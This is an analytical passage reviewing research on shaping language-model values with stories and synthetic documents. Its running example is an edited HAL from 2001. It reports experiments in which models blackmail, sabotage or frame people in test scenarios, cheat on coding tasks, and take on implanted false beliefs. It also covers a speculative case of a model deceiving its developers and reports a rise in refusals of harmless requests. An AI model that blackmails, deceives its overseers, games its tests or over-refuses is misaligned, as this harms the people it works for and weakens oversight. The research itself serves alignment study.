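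On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller and even the worst model did fairly well. On other tests, the order mostly disappeared. In conversations, including some based on real ChatGPT traffic, the two models trained on text about AI scored about the same on most tests, and at least as well as the model trained on neither set. The model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. On tasks where the models had to act, such as coding problems they could solve only by cheating, they did not differ significantly on average.

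The results agree where the tests were the same. They also agree on the oddest finding, that training on documents about badly behaved AI can make a model behave better than training without any extra documents. OpenAI suggests that documents about either good or bad AI may make questions of good conduct more prominent for the model. The researchers also mention a less welcome possibility, that the documents taught models to recognise a test.

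The two studies differ on how widely the lesson generalizes. Besides model size, several differences could explain this. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, while Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion in their main experiment. Tice and colleagues' post-training included safety training but not the long reasoning training that OpenAI's model received. Still, OpenAI's tests are closer to how people use these systems. A model's ability to choose the right answer about an imaginary AI may be as poor a guide to its conduct as the Romanian children's answers about the spilled water were to theirs.

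### Good examples and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested conduct more directly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 tasks at fictional companies where it had a chance to blackmail somebody, sabotage a rival's research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22 percent of the time on average. The researchers then tried several sets of training examples.

The obvious approach was to train on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. These examples were selected only for good conduct, and they lowered the rate only to 15 percent. For another set, the researchers told the model that produced the examples to think carefully about honesty, rules and its own uncertainty, then deleted those instructions before training. The assistant resisted in both sets, but in this one it explained its ethical reasons more often. This set lowered the rate to about 3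 percent. The result held when the researchers made all the sets the same size.

In an even better set, a person asks for advice about a moral dilemma, and the assistant answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The AI itself faces no temptation. About 3 million tokens of this advice matched the effect of 85 million tokens of the examples with reasons, which had lowered the rate to about 1 percent. Children in the honesty experiments never got such an indirect lesson. An equivalent would be reading them good advice about other people's dilemmas to discourage them from lying about a toy.

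The quality of the advice depended on a final edit, in which Claude reread its answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the question, made almost no difference.

This is the strongest result for rewriting in any of these experiments, but Claude's task differed from Wilhelm Grimm's. Claude was revising its own fresh draft, could change every sentence, and did not have to keep the twins. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer could get the same benefit by rewriting an existing story.

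It also leaves open whether the moral content or just the careful, thoughtful style made the difference. To separate the two, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had Claude write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on the constitution, and another 18,000 based on a handbook about careful work that contained no moral values. They used each set to train a small add-on for open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

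Models with the constitution's add-on were better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, while models with the careful-work add-on were worse at it than models with no add-on. The moral content therefore mattered, at least for these small models. The strongest version of the method, which subtracted the careful-work add-on from the constitution's, also raised the models' refusal rate by 10 to 18 percentage points on tests of harmless requests. Because every set mixed advice with stories, the experiment can't show whether the advice or the stories caused these effects.

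### How easily later training undoes the lesson

Most models go through a great deal of training after they see alignment data, just as a child who hears a good story goes on to hear many others. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues found that earlier documents can affect what a model learns later. Two models with identical later training adopted different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

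Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) got the same effect in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and then tried to make it fail. Their models, which had up to 110 billion parameters, chose ships and crews for trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, even at extra cost, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable, so the examples did not show which motive was right.

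When the researchers later made the two motives conflict, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time if its training had included text about the charter. They then repeated the practice stage with 164 of the examples (2 percent) changed so that the dispatcher plainly chose profit, and the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it still described the rules correctly and expressed a preference for them.

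A related test used a different model and replaced training on examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that work. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then took the profitable option anyway. Sauter and colleagues saw something similar in children, who paid more attention to what they could earn than to the story about George Washington.

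The charter had seven rules, but the practice examples covered only five. Training on documents about the charter raised the largest model's use of the other two from 19 to 53 percent. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those two rules with general descriptions of dispatchers who respect the rules. Models apparently need examples of a rule in use. Stories can provide them, which is a point in favour of Plutarch's and Campe's methods over a list of maxims.

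Other experiments show benefits that later training can weaken. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that a model trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals scored 77 percent on a test of that value, compared with 40 percent after ordinary instruction, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. In *Constitutional Midtraining*, later chat training gave every model some tendency to blackmail, but the tendency was weaker in models trained earlier on text about a constitution. The order of the material made little lasting difference. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* found that training on such documents helped on most tests and often added to the benefit of chat training.

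Developers have more control than parents usually do, because they also choose the later training and can try to make it agree with the stories. But a company might not notice 164 wrong examples out of 8,192.

### Retold novels and new stories

Some writers have proposed giving language models better fictional role models. *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction*, a page on the LessWrong forum, asks for stories about AI characters who are far more selfless than people usually are. It welcomes both new fiction and existing fiction that needs only "minor edits". It asks contributors to list each fault and suggest a correction, a form of patching similar to Bowdler's.

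The largest attempt to build such a collection used retelling instead. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron announced 5,000 novels that language models had written around existing plots. One is *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion who "doesn't turn evil in the third act". Aaron got the plots for roughly the first 2,000 by asking chatbots to summarise popular public-domain fiction scene by scene. The other plots came from a collection of summaries. Each book was also given three stock plot devices to make it less predictable.

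Aaron reused old plots because models were bad at constructing new ones. The models did not keep track of which questions a story had raised, and they failed to stop at the right place. Borrowing a plot solved much of this problem, and some of the results were "nearly enjoyable to read". One commenter doubted that recycling plots was the best method but thought it was the cheapest that worked. Models that train on these novels have very likely also trained on the original *Huckleberry Finn*, which has no AI character.

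Tice and colleagues tested the retold novels during midtraining. They also tested nearly 29,000 new stories about a kind of benevolent being with an invented name, and then told the model that it was one of these beings. Both kinds of fiction did much worse than the documents built around particular dilemmas. The new stories brought the rate of bad answers below the unedited model's, but the researchers had also removed most other text about AI from the training data, which lowers the rate even without stories.

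They suggest that too much of the fiction is about things other than the AI's decision. Their figures imply that the average retold novel was about 170,000 tokens long, and most of those tokens must have been about plot, scenery and people other than the AI. The documents were short and dealt only with the AI's decision. They also had the advantage of resembling the test.

*Special Persona Training*, a follow-up to Aaron's post, describes how the new stories were varied. Their settings range from ancient Egypt to Song dynasty China, and each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. Some principles were hard to dramatise. A story against racism seems to need a racist character, and the models writing the stories were reluctant to include one. Plato's poets would have had the same difficulty if the city had let them show only good men. The author became more pessimistic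 about fiction as an efficient way to shape a model's character, and thought that simple, repetitive statements might work better.

Anthropic's stories had better results. Kutasov and colleagues used about 12,000 stories, averaging some 2,500 tokens each. They were openly fictional and had nothing to do with blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and the narrator explained how the AI character thought through a problem, set limits or stayed calm. Adding the stories to documents about the constitution reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a larger set of documents and stories together, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In related tests, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

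Nobody knows why these stories worked when the others did so little. They were shorter, gave the character's reasons, and were used to train a more capable model. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the attention to psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked too. The results do suggest that a story can teach a model something without passing for fact. A reply to *Alignment pretraining could backfire* goes further and recommends telling models outright that such stories are synthetic.

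No published experiment seems to have compared patched stories with new ones. The test by Tice and colleagues comes closest, but their *Huckleberry Finn* was a retelling from a summary, with little or none of Twain's wording left. It also differed from the new stories in length, subject and whom the model was supposed to identify with. A fair comparison would need three sets of stories: existing stories about AI, copies of them with only the AI's conduct changed, and new stories that match the changed copies in length and lessons. Researchers would then train identical models, one on each set.

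The originals matter because patching might have an advantage that these experiments could not detect. A new story takes up room in the training text, so every page of scenery uses space that other text could fill. A patched story replaces one that the model would have been trained on anyway, and removes a bad example while adding a good one. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding the good example would do more than removing the bad one, but they never made both changes within the same story.

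## Contradictions between an edited story and what a model already knows

An edited story can replace a bad example only if the reader has no other way to encounter the original, as with a child who owned only the 1857 "Rapunzel". A language model's training text usually includes the original too, along with plot summaries, reviews, study guides and quotations. Editing one copy of the story doesn't change these other texts.

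### How much of a famous book a model can reproduce

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, repeating this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is strict, because to reach it a model must give each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average. In books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached it.

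Most of the models had memorized little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It produced an almost perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D", with some help at the chapter breaks. It had memorized less than half a percent of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

A model can learn famous passages from a book without being trained on the book itself. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete the lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama that appear in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations that people have copied widely online.

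Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) simply asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to continue the first Harry Potter book, and recovered 77 percent of it from Gemini and 70 percent from Grok. Most of their attempts on other copyrighted books recovered a tenth or less. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that a description of the plot can be enough to make a model reproduce an author's exact words, and that post-training hides the memorized text without removing it.

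A model can also know a story without knowing its wording. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), Fu, Conde and colleagues had two models summarize the plots of 25 classics, including *Hamlet* and *Huckleberry Finn*, once from memory and once from the full text. The full text usually produced a more complete summary, but for a few books, such as *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summary from memory sometimes scored higher. According to *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), three models writing in Urdu all reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare" exactly, but almost nothing of the plots of Urdu classics.

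Models don't necessarily repeat what they have memorized. *StoryScope* (2026) checked thousands of stories by five recent models and found long near-verbatim overlaps with human stories in at most 0.32 percent of them. The clearest cases involved much-reprinted works such as *Heart of Darkness*, which is a problem for editors because well-known stories are also the ones most worth editing.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that when a model has memorized a passage, it gives the original next word an overwhelmingly higher probability than plausible alternatives. Suppose a model gives the original word a probability of 99 percent and the editor's replacement 0.01 percent. Training changes a model most where its predictions are worst, so the replacement changes it a great deal and the unaltered words barely change it, as an editor would want. But every unedited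 copy in the same training text pushes the prediction back towards the original word.

### An illustration: HAL without the murders

The following edit is an invented example. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It reports that part of the antenna is about to fail, but the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with the part. They agree in private to disconnect HAL if it has made a mistake, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole during a spacewalk, cuts off life support to three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an airlock, disconnects HAL and travels on alone.

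If a developer tries to make HAL a better role model by deleting the killings and the refusal, the rest of the film stops making sense.

| What the editor kept | What is wrong with it now |
|---|---|
| HAL reads the astronauts' lips | The scene leads up to a betrayal that never comes |
| Bowman forces his way in through an airlock | Nobody has locked him out |
| HAL admits to some very poor decisions | It has made one mistake, about the antenna |
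| Bowman disconnects HAL while it begs him to stop | HAL has harmed nobody |
| Bowman reaches Jupiter alone | Four other people should be on board |

The disconnection is the worst of these, because the cut makes the man seem cruel instead of the computer. A model trained on this version would read about an AI that behaves well and is shut down by its crew anyway, which is not the lesson the developer intended.

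An editor could repair the story by also changing everything the edit affects. HAL might tell the astronauts that it knows their plan and help them find out whether it is malfunctioning. But then all five crew members would reach Jupiter, and the editor would have to rewrite the last part of the film, in which Bowman is alone.

Even a flawless new version would contradict other texts. The sequel, *2010*, explains why HAL killed the crew. Critics discuss the murders, and writers on AI safety cite HAL as a warning. People who have never seen the film joke with "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", HAL's line when he refuses to let Bowman in. A developer could try to edit these texts too, but a search for HAL's name wouldn't find the joke. A broader search, like the one Tice and colleagues used to remove discussion of AI, would catch far more than the texts about HAL.

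The edit would also conflict with what the model has already learned. A model trained on all those texts will presumably answer "HAL" when asked who killed Frank Poole. After training on the new version as well, it might still answer "HAL", or it might answer that no one killed him. It might also give one answer in a film quiz and the other when continuing the story. Experiments on other subjects have found this last kind of inconsistency.

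### Harry Potter with the names changed

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books by changing the words in them. Their purpose was not moral, but they faced problems that someone editing stories for moral instruction would also face. They had GPT-4 pick out expressions specific to the books from passages of the text and suggest an ordinary substitute for each. This produced a dictionary of about 1,500 terms, in which Harry became Jon, Hogwarts became Mystic Academy and Quidditch became Skyball.

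"Who's Harry Potter?" ran the altered books through a small version of Llama 2 and recorded what the model predicted at each point. It then trained the model to make those predictions after the original text, rather than simply training it on the altered books. A model that has never heard of Harry Potter might complete "Harry Potter studies" with "art", and the aim was for Llama 2 to do the same instead of predicting "magic".

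The method went wrong when a name appeared twice. In a sentence where Harry walks up to someone and introduces himself, the model would read "Harry" at the beginning but learn to end with "my name is Jon". Eldan and Russinovich found that this made the model's writing inconsistent, so they trained it only on the first appearance of each term in a block of text and lowered the probability of a substitute wherever the original term had already appeared.

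Afterwards the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and named a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends. Its scores on general tests hardly changed.

Later tests showed that the model still knew a great deal about Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich had measured how readily it continued a passage with Harry Potter material, which they had trained it not to do, and it scored 77 percent lower than the original model. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, asked it trivia questions instead. It did about as well as the original, and better on questions that needed a short written answer. For easy questions, they could also read the correct answer from its internal activity as accurately as from the original's. Showing it a few lines from the first book, or a summary, brought back some of the familiarity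 it had lost. The training had also unintentionally made it less familiar with English mythology.

The two groups that tested the model in Russian got different results. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model correctly explained in Russian who Dumbledore was. Lynch and colleagues found that the forgetting largely carried over into Russian, but they used the original measure, while the other group asked direct questions. A developer who trained a model on a kinder HAL could be misled in the same way by testing only how it continues scenes from the film.

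### Teaching a model something it has reason to doubt

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to remove the model's knowledge of the books without putting anything in its place. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to replace true beliefs with false ones. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. Some claims were plausible, such as that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour in 2022, and others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

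Before generating any documents, they wrote a description of a world in which the claim was true, including its consequences. If gravity obeyed a different law, for example, the year might have a different length, and the documents had to be consistent about that. Editing a story takes the same work, because a change in one place has to be carried through the rest.

Models acted on the more plausible beliefs in practical tasks, and kept to them when another model spent four turns arguing that the beliefs were wrong. The absurd beliefs were less stable. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it. The researchers could also train a simple classifier to distinguish most of the implanted claims from true ones by the model's internal activity, though it failed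 to detect the most plausible claims.

The claim that HAL is innocent doesn't contradict physics, but it does contradict a great many texts, so it may be closer to the false law of gravity than to the claim about the golfer. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false claim before training predicted fairly well whether the claim would take hold. This suggests that an editor would do better to change an obscure story than a famous one.

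Models also used the new beliefs to draw conclusions about other subjects. The false law of gravity changed one model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. A model might also reason from the clues left in an edited story. If Bowman switches off the ship's computer and arrives at Jupiter without his crew, a model that had never heard of the murders might still conclude that the computer had done something terrible.

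Slocum and colleagues also tested what makes documents persuasive, starting with poor ones that contradicted the description of the imaginary world and had unfilled blanks such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly made the documents much more persuasive, while making them look more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were real and respected, invented, or missing altogether. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. These results suggest that anyone editing stories for a model should work on consistency before period detail.

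### Altered versions of familiar puzzles

A simpler experiment shows an unmodified model an altered text to see whether it answers from the text or from memory. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which involves no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

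Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9 percent of the original riddles right but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. Nearly all their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

A hundred people who took the same test showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5 percent on the originals and 80.5 percent on the altered riddles. The comparison slightly favors the people, because the researchers excluded answers from those who already knew the riddle. Someone who had heard the riddle about the horse might well have given the same answer to the altered version about Monday.

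The models answered without extended reasoning, and such reasoning might have let them catch the change. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the altered riddles, and newer models may do better. Riddles are also very short, and nobody seems to have run the same test on edited classics. A long edited story contains many more reminders of the original than a riddle does, but also many more clues that it has been changed.

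Altered facts cause similar trouble. According to *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), models that must assume something contrary to what they learned often fall back on their stored knowledge. At other times they rely too heavily on the new premise and neglect knowledge they still need. Pretraining on counterfactual examples made models better at this kind of reasoning, but it could make them worse on factual tasks. Altering thousands of well-known stories without saying so might also make a model worse on factual tasks.

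### Whether labelled fiction avoids the conflict

Different versions of a story can coexist without contradiction. Cordelia dies in Shakespeare's *King Lear* and lives in Nahum Tate's, and anyone who knows which play is which can believe both statements. A developer could likewise present the new HAL as "an alternative version of *2001* in which the computer protects the crew". The model would learn that this version exists without having to give up anything it knew about the film.

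Labelling edited stories as fiction answers the objection that they teach a model falsehoods. The label need not stop the model from learning the lesson, since the stories that Kutasov and colleagues used were clearly fictional and still improved Claude's conduct. But those stories were new and had no famous original to contradict, so they show little about how well a labelled rewrite of HAL's story would work. Slocum and colleagues' finding about sources doesn't settle this either. They changed the people and institutions in their documents, but every document presented the claim as true and none was labelled as fiction.

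One of their side experiments points to a possible drawback. They told a model, without training it, to pretend that a false claim was true. It kept up the pretence when questioned directly, but much less when also told to scrutinize its own reasoning. A developer should welcome this if the claim is about the plot of a film, but it would be a problem if the model also treated HAL's good behaviour as applying only inside the story.

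A label can't fix the story itself, and Bowman would still be disconnecting a harmless computer. The label may also get separated from the text, because developers often cut long documents into pieces for training, and a note on the first page won't be in the same piece as the airlock scene.

HAL's name may be another obstacle. Kutasov and colleagues ran a test in which an AI could sabotage a rival's research, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If models expect different behavior from different names, a story about a reformed HAL might mostly teach them to expect better behavior from HAL. The developer could rename the computer and the crew, which would also remove most of the conflict with other texts. But the story would then keep little of *2001* except a computer on a spaceship, which a new story could also include.

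## Signs of editing that a model might learn

A rewritten story can conflict with other texts, and the editing can also leave traces in the passage itself, such as a gap or a sudden change of style. A capable model might learn to discount text with such traces, or even to distrust the people who altered it. This can happen only if the edits leave detectable signs, the model detects them, and it learns differently from text that contains them.

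### Whether edits are detectable

A developer altering stories by the thousand would use a language model, and software can often detect the edits. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, trained a detector on human-written texts paired with AI-edited versions. A program aligned each pair and marked every word in the edited version as kept, substituted or inserted. The trained detector doesn't need the original to estimate how likely it is that an AI edited each word and how big the change was.

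MixDetect scores a random edited word higher than a random unedited one about 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It can also sort whole texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated. Its best version scored 0.916 out of 1 on this task, 0.893 on text from an unfamiliar family of models, and 0.865 on emails, which its training data did not include. An earlier detector, EditLens, scored 0.674 on the emails.

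MixDetect responds to an AI's way of writing more than to editing itself. When people revised human-written drafts, the average score stayed at about 0.011, while AI-edited versions of the same drafts averaged 0.594. Deleted words have no position in the edited text, so the detector never learned to detect deletions and would probably miss Bowdler's cuts. Light AI corrections changed the scores only slightly. When professional writers revised AI-generated passages, one version of the detector scored them lower in 96.8 percent of cases. A developer could therefore hide many of the signs, but paying writers to revise millions of documents would be expensive.

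A language model might learn to recognize edits even though nobody trains it specifically to do so, because training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the next word, including an AI's style. Slocum and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rate how artificial their synthetic documents looked, and it rated those on most subjects as highly artificial. An AI wrote these documents in full, so a few changed sentences in a human story would presumably be harder to spot.

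### Whether a model registers altered words

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested how models react when someone else alters their output. Nineteen open models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "scarf", and the model had to continue from there.

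Cetoli measured the reaction partly by surprisal, which is high when a model gave a low probability to the token that appeared:

sₜ = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the earlier tokens. Surprisal is 0 for a token with a probability of 1, about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01.

Cetoli left out the swapped word, which the model had not chosen, and compared the surprisal of the next eight tokens with the average for an undisturbed answer to the same question. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54. At the largest rise, the typical token had just under 60 percent of its usual probability. Because the models generated these tokens themselves and always picked the most likely one, the rise means their predictions had become less certain.

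Their answers seldom explained why. Three of the 19 models also judged all the replies. By majority vote, they found that between 1 and 46 percent of replies, depending on the model, remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than one in a thousand said that a word had been substituted. Asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." Others attributed the odd word to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. The model with the largest rise in surprisal commented on the odd word in only 13 percent of its replies, so a large rise did not reliably lead to a comment.

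This is only indirect evidence about training, because the models were already in use. Their parameters did not change, and they were continuing their own sentences instead of learning from somebody else's. The swaps were also much cruder than competent editing, which could make HAL help the crew without adding anything as out of place as a canoe.

Surprisal does affect training, because a model changes most at the words it predicts worst. An edit that raises surprisal therefore probably has the immediate effect of making the model learn more from the edited words, rather than discounting them. Surprisal also can't be used to tell an editor's odd word from an author's.

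### Whether models learn less from a source with a bad record

Developers usually train models on text without information about its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, points out that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Signs of editing could become one of these features if they predicted something useful about the text.

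*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) showed that this kind of learning is possible. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings. They then wrote short definitions linking strings to names, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" stands for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a tag representing a source. The tags were also random, so the tags themselves gave the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model no basis for favoring one over another.

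In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions with one of two tags, along with questions and answers about the people defined. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, so if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions with the other tag never agreed with the answers.

In the second stage, the model was trained on definitions of new strings, again with both tags, but no questions. When the researchers then asked about the new strings, the model answered better if the definition had the tag that had been reliable in the first stage. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned.

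The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. When the researchers made 5 percent of the tags wrong, the model relied more on a definition's tag than on whether the definition agreed with the answers. A source's reputation could therefore outweigh the evidence about a particular statement.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not fully know why this happens. The first stage may leave the model in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves its answers about the same person, and their measurements partly support this explanation. It is harder to explain why the model, when asked directly for the name behind a string, did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. A new source may therefore not start at a disadvantage.

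If the finding carries over to ordinary text, signs of editing would do harm only if they usually appeared in text that was a poor guide to the rest of the training data. A model might learn to discount a recognisable style if a thousand famous stories were rewritten in it and each contradicted its own reviews and sequels, but might learn to trust that style if the stories were new and consistent. But the experiment used artificial data, and nobody has shown the effect with the text that developers use.

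Newer work suggests that labels without such a record have much less effect. Slocum and colleagues began each false document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The warning weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the technique did not help either. When asked, the model could easily tell from the warning that the documents were false, but it still learned from them.

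The two studies are compatible, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave each tag a history of being right or wrong, whereas Slocum and colleagues only added a warning that the text was false. Maini and colleagues used warning tokens to help a program choose the model's words, not to change how much the model learned from a passage.

Apparent authority also seems to matter sometimes. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that references to trusted institutions were especially effective in documents meant to increase compassion, though Slocum and colleagues found no benefit from respected names. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models in use weigh claims from different sources, they respond more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. If training worked the same way, attributing an edited text to an obscure source would weaken its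 effect more than attributing it to an unreliable one.

### Whether synthetic stories could make models distrust their makers

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that stories about good AI may work on moderately capable models, but that models that understand a great deal about their own training may do worse than discount them. Such a model could recognise the stories as fabricated, partly because no other text refers to them. It would then look for a character that fits its situation, such as the fictional child who discovers that its parents have hidden the world from it, resents them and rebels. A model that took on this role might deceive its developers. The post favours honest material such as Claude's constitution, which sets out principles without trying to change the model's picture of the world.

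The author calls this speculative, and people who replied pointed out that it has no direct evidence. One thought a model given a good start was less likely to resent it than a model without one was to resent its later training. The same person cited Slocum and colleagues to argue that the apparent source of a document has mattered little so far. The author answered that those experiments used about 20 million tokens per claim, while alignment pretraining uses billions, and that larger models might treat synthetic stories the way today's models treat absurd claims.

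Another reply questioned whether a model could ever be in a position to feel deceived. It would have to understand its situation while it was still reading the stories, or remember them in detail afterwards. By then it would also have read synthetic text written for many other purposes, and would have no obvious reason to object to the stories in particular. The author thought it might object to them because, unlike the stories, a synthetic maths exercise makes no claims about the world.

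Models retain some information about their training. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to distinguish facts learned early from facts learned late, with about 90 percent accuracy. Researchers could also train models to report this difference. These results make it more plausible that a model could later detect editing, but a model could report when it learned a fact without resenting whoever supplied it.

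The nearest evidence of harm comes from a study that used wrong answers rather than edited stories. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers to maths problems, then asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal bad intentions. After training on mildly wrong answers, 4 percent of its replies were misaligned. After training on the most absurd ones, more than 60 percent were.

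They also taught models false versions of 12 recent news events, using two sets of training answers. To produce the first set, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it. To produce the second, they described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They deleted these instructions before training. The second set did less harm for 11 of the 12 events, and models behaved worse the more they still represented the true version internally. Filters for harmful content could not identify the more dangerous set.

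A simpler explanation than distrust of a developer is that the models learned to act like someone who says things they don't believe. The result is still a good reason not to train a model to answer that HAL killed nobody. Labelling the story as fiction should avoid the problem, though Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test stories or synthetic documents.

The post's author and its critics agreed that developers could tell models what the stories are for. One commenter suggested that a good explanation should still work when the model knows its developers chose that explanation to influence it. A new story labelled as fiction easily meets this standard. An edited classic presented as the original does not, because the model has probably learned the original too. Adding a notice could solve this, since the model would then know that somebody had changed the text, as did the Japanese pupils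 who inked their own textbooks.

The wording of the notice matters. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend a false claim was true, the model did not come to believe the claim. A developer who tells a model to play a kind AI might similarly teach it only to play the part. It would be safer to say that the story is invented and shows how the developer hopes the model will behave.

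The notice may also work better beside the story than in a separate document. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that learned to cheat on training tasks, which can make them behave badly elsewhere. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the models behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. Synthetic documents made models state and defend the idea that cheating was acceptable, but did not prevent the bad behavior in the same way.

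### An experiment that could decide between them

OpenAI's comparison of models trained on documents about good AI, bad AI or neither is a useful template because every model went through the same later training. Researchers could test the effect of editing by training identical models on four versions of existing stories about AI.

| Stories | What the model learns about them |
|---|---|
| The originals | Title and author |
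| Edited copies in which the AI behaves well | Title and author, as if nothing had changed |
| The same edited copies | What the developer changed, and why |
| New stories with the same lessons | That they are fiction written for training |

The researchers would next train every model on true but unfamiliar facts, half written in the style of the edited stories and half in an ordinary human style. If the models trained on unannounced edits learned less from the edited style than the models trained on the originals did, the first group would have learned to discount that style. This would repeat the second stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, with real editing traces in place of random tags.

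To test for distrust, the researchers would give half the models in each group an accurate account of how the developer had prepared their stories, and the other half an equally long text about something else. They would then measure whether the models believed true statements from the developer, reported their own mistakes and interfered with safety monitoring. The tests should look like ordinary work, so that models are less likely to behave well just because they know they are being tested.

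If the post is right, learning about the edits should do the most damage to models trained on unannounced edits, and more damage to larger models. If its critics are right, learning about them should make little difference to any group. A null result in today's models would not rule out trouble in more capable ones, so the researchers should test several sizes and look for a trend. They would also learn whether announcing the edits weakens the lesson. If it doesn't, developers would have little reason not to announce them, whether or not the post is right about distrust.
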